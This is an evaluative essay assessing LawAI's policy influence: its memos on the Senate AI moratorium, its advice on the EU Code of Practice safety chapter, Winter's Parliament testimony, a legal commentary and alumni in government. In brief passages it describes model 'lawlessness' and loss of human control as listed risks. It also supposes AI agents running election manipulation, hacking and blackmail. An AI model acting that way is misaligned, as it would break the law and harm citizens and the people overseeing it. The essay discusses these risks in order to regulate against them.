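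Citations in official documents would be better evidence, because an official has to decide to include them. The annual report doesn't list any bill, committee report or agency rule that cites LawAI's research, although such a list would help LawAI's case. The omission matters more for its articles than for its private work, because agencies often footnote the articles they rely on, while a statute doesn't credit a lawyer who fixed a clause for a senator. Even a citation wouldn't prove that the research influenced a decision, since officials sometimes look for a source after they have made up their minds.

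Influence on federal rulemaking is easier to trace, because an agency has to respond to significant comments when it issues a final rule. A reader could compare LawAI's comment with the agency's response and see whether the rule's text changed. Most of LawAI's American work in 2025 concerned Congress, the states and the White House, where officials rarely have to explain whose advice they rejected.

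### What the moratorium memos could have added

Others had already made the general argument that the moratorium broke the Senate's budget rules. IAPP's *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules* explained the problem when the proposal first appeared in the House. Several senators had raised it before Ted Cruz's committee rewrote the text on 5 June, according to Mintz's *Senate Parliamentarian Approves Ted Cruz's Rewritten 10-Year State AI Law Moratorium* (2025).

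Arnold and Bullock wrote their private memo on the budget rules three weeks later, after the Senate parliamentarian had accepted the rewritten version. The memo gave opponents two new, specific objections at a late stage, and Arnold and Bullock thought the parliamentarian had not ruled on either. When they published it, they confirmed in a note at the top that the analysis applied to the text as of 2:50 p.m. on 30 June, less than a day before the vote.

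The moratorium also had many powerful opponents. A bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general called it "sweeping and wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts" to prevent known harms from AI, according to National Law Review's *Necessary Standard or Federal Overreach*. South Carolina's Republican attorney general and Colorado's Democratic one both spoke against it. State legislators also lobbied Congress, according to Raw Story's *'Reject this': State lawmakers beg Congress to ditch key megabill provision* (2025). Attorneys general have their own lawyers, who could have analyzed the broadband clause without the institute's help.

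The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. At least 49 more senators would have had to vote to keep it, and legal memos are unlikely to have changed that many votes.

That calculation is a little unfair to LawAI, because the question was less settled than the final count suggests. Two days before the vote, Marsha Blackburn agreed to a compromise with Cruz that might have kept a five-year version alive. She abandoned it on 30 June, saying that the wording did not protect the people who most needed it, and the remaining support then collapsed. If LawAI made a difference, it was probably to her decision. Arnold and Bullock had concluded that the compromise would probably fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about, which is close to the reason she gave.

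But musicians' groups and child safety campaigners had the same worry and much closer ties to a senator from Tennessee. LawAI's annual report doesn't list her office among those it briefed. The memos may have helped her staff explain a decision she was already under heavy pressure to make. An aide's account of what the office read that weekend would be stronger evidence than press coverage.

### The EU Code of Practice

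The EU AI Act gives companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models broad duties, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risks". The Code of Practice explains how a company can meet those duties. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool written by independent experts. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025 and later confirmed, with the AI Board, that following it is an adequate way to show compliance.

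The Commission's page on the Code lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the act but must prove their compliance another way.

Winter advised on the safety and security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. It contains ten commitments. For a company that plans to release a new frontier model, they work roughly like this:

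1. The company writes a safety framework. It sets levels of risk, lists the safeguards it would need at each level, and estimates when its models will reach the next one. It must finish the framework at least two weeks before release and send an unredacted copy to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
2. It identifies the risks its model could create. Four are always on the list: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
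3. It tests the model for each risk. Its evaluators need access to a version with as few safeguards as possible, and 20 working days is a suitable time for most tests. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.
4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again.
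5. It reports the results to the AI Office. After release it watches for problems, reports serious incidents, and reviews the framework at least once a year.

The company must also protect the model's weights from thieves and from its own staff, and make named people responsible for managing risk. The largest weakness is the fourth step, where the company sets its own standard for acceptable risk. It has to justify that standard to the AI Office, so the safeguard depends on whether the office has people who can recognise a bad justification.

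Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on technology and security, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. It also thought the chapter might influence norms outside Europe. Advice that changed this text could therefore matter more than most of LawAI's writing.

### Winter's part in it

LawAI describes Winter's role in slightly different ways. Its annual report says he had a "unique legal advisory role" for the AI Office on the drafting of the chapter, while its profile page, *Prof Christoph Winter*, says he "previously served as legal advisor" to the Code itself. *Dr Christoph Winter*, a profile from the University of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), gives some outside support by describing him as an adviser to the AI Office. But people often write their own entries for such pages, so this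 is less independent than it looks.

Winter is not among the nine chairs and vice-chairs listed on the chapter's cover, and his name doesn't appear on the Commission's page about the Code. That is weak evidence against LawAI's account, since official documents often leave out legal advisers. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that the Commission had appointed them to lead the drafting. They worked for nine months, through several rounds of comments from companies, campaigners and independent experts. More than 400 organisations and individuals took part in the opening consultation on the whole Code, according to Goethe University Frankfurt's *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt*.

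A legal adviser could still have mattered. The chairs wrote that they had to deal with "challenging legal constraints", and each commitment in the chapter cites the articles of the AI Act it rests on. The code would invite a lawsuit if it demanded more than the act allows, and would be useless if it demanded less. A lawyer can change a text a great deal by telling the drafters which sentences won't survive in court, but nobody has published what Winter told them.

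The word "lawlessness" in the Code may reflect LawAI's work. A week after the Code was published, Winter told the European Parliament that it lists "lawlessness" among the model tendencies that contribute to systemic risk. This is very close to the concern behind law-following AI, a proposal Winter and his co-authors had published two months earlier, when he was advising, or had recently advised, on the Code.

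The link is plausible but unproven. Others besides LawAI worry that an AI agent might break the law, and other researchers also sent the drafters comments. Successive drafts could show when the word "lawlessness" entered the text, but not who suggested it. The Code also requires a company only to consider lawlessness when it looks for the sources of a risk, not to build an agent that refuses illegal orders. Winter said that nobody can yet measure lawlessness reliably, so the AI Office would struggle to enforce even this requirement.

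Elsewhere, LawAI and the chairs may have reached the same views independently. The chairs asked the Commission to update its compute threshold because they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and the existing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. LawAI has argued for years that thresholds need updating, but so have many others who work on them.

### Testimony in Brussels

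On 17 July 2025, Winter spoke to the European Parliament's special committee on the European Democracy Shield, an EU plan to protect elections and public debate from interference. Members of two other committees also took part. LawAI's *Christoph Winter's remarks to the European Parliament on AI Agents and Democracy* (2025) contains the full text of his remarks and a link to Parliament's recording.

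Winter began with Slovakia's 2023 election, when a fake audio recording of a candidate discussing vote-buying circulated 48 hours before the polls opened, too late for fact-checkers to respond. He expected AI agents to make this much worse by running manipulation campaigns, hacking electoral systems and attacking fact-checkers at the same time. He recommended that the EU require agents to follow the law by design, so that they would refuse to blackmail officials or suppress political speech. He accepted that much harmful persuasion is legal and would continue.

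He also recommended giving the AI Office more staff, because somebody there has to be able to test a company's claim that its agent follows the law. He pointed out that Meta had reportedly offered one researcher €190 million, more than the office's whole budget.

Winter was one of many people who asked for a larger AI Office, and the committee had heard much of this from others, or could have. The Code's chairs had made a more detailed request a week earlier, for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, 200 working on the AI Act overall, faster recruitment and higher pay. The European Parliament's *Generative AI and Democracy* (2025) includes materials from five other speakers at the hearing, including the linguist Emily Bender. One of the five, Alexis Prokopiev, brought his own organisation's recommendations, according to Make.org's *European Democracy Shield*.

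Law-following AI was the more distinctive request, but the committee could do little more than recommend it, because with few exceptions only the Commission can propose EU legislation. The committee adopted its findings in June 2026 by 20 votes to 9, with 2 abstentions. The Brussels Times' *MEPs step up fight against foreign meddling with EU resilience centre plan* described proposals against foreign interference, disinformation and attacks on infrastructure, with Russia as the main threat. Winter, by contrast, had mostly warned about obedient agents in the hands of a country's own leaders.

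The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) has made a stronger kind of claim about the same committee. It coordinated several organisations that lobbied for amendments to the committee's draft. EPD's *The European Parliament's Democracy Shield Report* argues that their work led to important changes in the final version. EPD has as much reason as LawAI to exaggerate, but readers can compare the draft, the amendments and the final text. LawAI has offered nothing similar for its testimony.

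### The Cambridge Commentary

LawAI's commentary on the EU's rules for general-purpose AI reaches officials more slowly. European lawyers rely heavily on commentaries, which explain a statute provision by provision, especially when courts have not yet interpreted the law. LawAI wants this one to inform public authorities and scholars.

If the Commission fined a company for testing its model with outdated methods, the company might reply that its methods were good enough, and the court would have to decide what the act requires. With no earlier judgment on the question, lawyers on both sides would look for respected authors who agreed with them. If the judges adopted a reading from the Cambridge Commentary, LawAI would have affected the law in every EU country without speaking to any officials.

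It is too early to expect courts to cite LawAI's commentary on the EU AI Act. LawAI began publishing the chapters in early 2026, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models. Cases will take years to reach a judgment. The EU's top court also seldom cites scholars by name, although the advocates general who advise it often do. Judges will also be able to use other publishers' commentaries on the Act.

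Winter is general editor of a commentary on rules that he helped the AI Office explain in the Code. He probably understands the text better than most outsiders as a result, but he may also be inclined to defend it. Readers would benefit from knowing which parts he worked on.

### Alumni in government

LawAI's former staff and fellows may be its most direct route into government. According to the annual report, two former research scholars joined the European AI Office in 2025, and two more had accepted offers to start in 2026, along with a former summer fellow. If the office reached the 200 staff that the Code's chairs wanted for the AI Act, these five would make up 2.5% of them, a large share for one small nonprofit.

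The annual report doesn't name them. One may be Lauritz Morlock, a legal officer at the AI Office who previously worked for "an Institute at the intersection of Law and AI", according to a speaker profile from Lexxion, a German legal publisher. The institute is probably LawAI, though the profile doesn't name it.

The evidence for other countries is thinner. In its annual report, LawAI writes that fellowship alumni have taken law and policy roles at the UK's AI institute. On its About page, it claims "senior roles" for alumni at several institutions, including the US government, which is missing from the annual report's list. LawAI gives no names or job titles for either country. The one American official whom the annual report describes in detail, Alexandra Jumper, was a State Department lawyer before she joined LawAI, where she is a former fellow and now a research scholar.

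When a former LawAI employee takes a government job, it does not mean the government has adopted LawAI's advice. She works for the government and may conclude that LawAI is wrong. But she knows its research and may open a memo that an official unfamiliar with the institute would ignore. Such ties are common in specialised fields, and they are also why critics of effective altruism's role in AI policy pay attention to staffing. Because LawAI has corporate clients, it would be useful to know how the AI Office handles advice from an institute that used to employ some of the office's lawyers.

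It is harder to say what would have happened without LawAI. The AI Office would almost certainly have filled the jobs, since it was hiring anyway and the many applications for LawAI's fellowships suggest that plenty of lawyers want to work on AI. But it might have hired people who knew less about general-purpose models, since few lawyers had studied that part of the act before 2025. The two former research scholars had studied it as LawAI employees, so their experience probably helped the office from the first day. This is less certain for people who spent only a summer at LawAI.

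### From caution to advice

In 2022 the Legal Priorities Project had little policy experience and planned only to join existing efforts. It worried about polarising an issue or locking in a poor policy. It also wanted to avoid the "unilateralist's curse", in which any of many groups can take a risky step alone, and the group that most overrates the step goes ahead.

It had correspondingly modest evidence of its influence. Besides its work on the Maastricht Principles, it had done unpublished research for a British bill and a United Nations declaration on future generations. It reported positive feedback from policymakers in several jurisdictions, without naming them. One student who had used its funding to organise a reading group became a "Future Generations Global Ambassador" at the office of the Welsh commissioner for future generations.

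Three years later LawAI was drafting model laws for state and federal legislatures, briefing Congress and advising the EU's regulator. This work is much closer to government decisions, and the invitations show that officials had started to seek the group out. LawAI has mostly kept to its rule about joining existing efforts. Others started the Code of Practice, California's working group and the fight over the moratorium. The main exception is law-following AI, which LawAI invented and then asked a legislature to require.

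The group's access to government has improved more than the evidence of its influence there. It cited praise from unnamed policymakers in 2022 and briefings for unnamed staff in 2025.

### Outside assessments

Founders Pledge's *Institute for Law & AI (LawAI)* is the most favourable outside assessment, but it gives no examples to support its praise for LawAI's guidance and trainees. That praise covers at most three of the five items in the table, because officials can value guidance without adopting it.

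Founders Pledge may have seen private evidence, because charity evaluators often talk to people who have used a group's work. But it also raises money for LawAI, so it has an interest in the group's success, and its reputation would suffer if its recommendation looked wrong. Its opinion is therefore better evidence that LawAI persuades donors than that it persuades governments.

An independent evaluator could learn much more at fairly low cost. It could ask 20 congressional aides which analyses of the moratorium they had used, without mentioning LawAI, and count how many named it. For the Code, it could ask the nine chairs and vice-chairs which sentences changed on legal advice. Some would probably refuse to answer, and the rest might not remember well after more than a year. LawAI could help by asking officials, soon after each briefing, what they had planned to do before it and whether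 they changed their minds.
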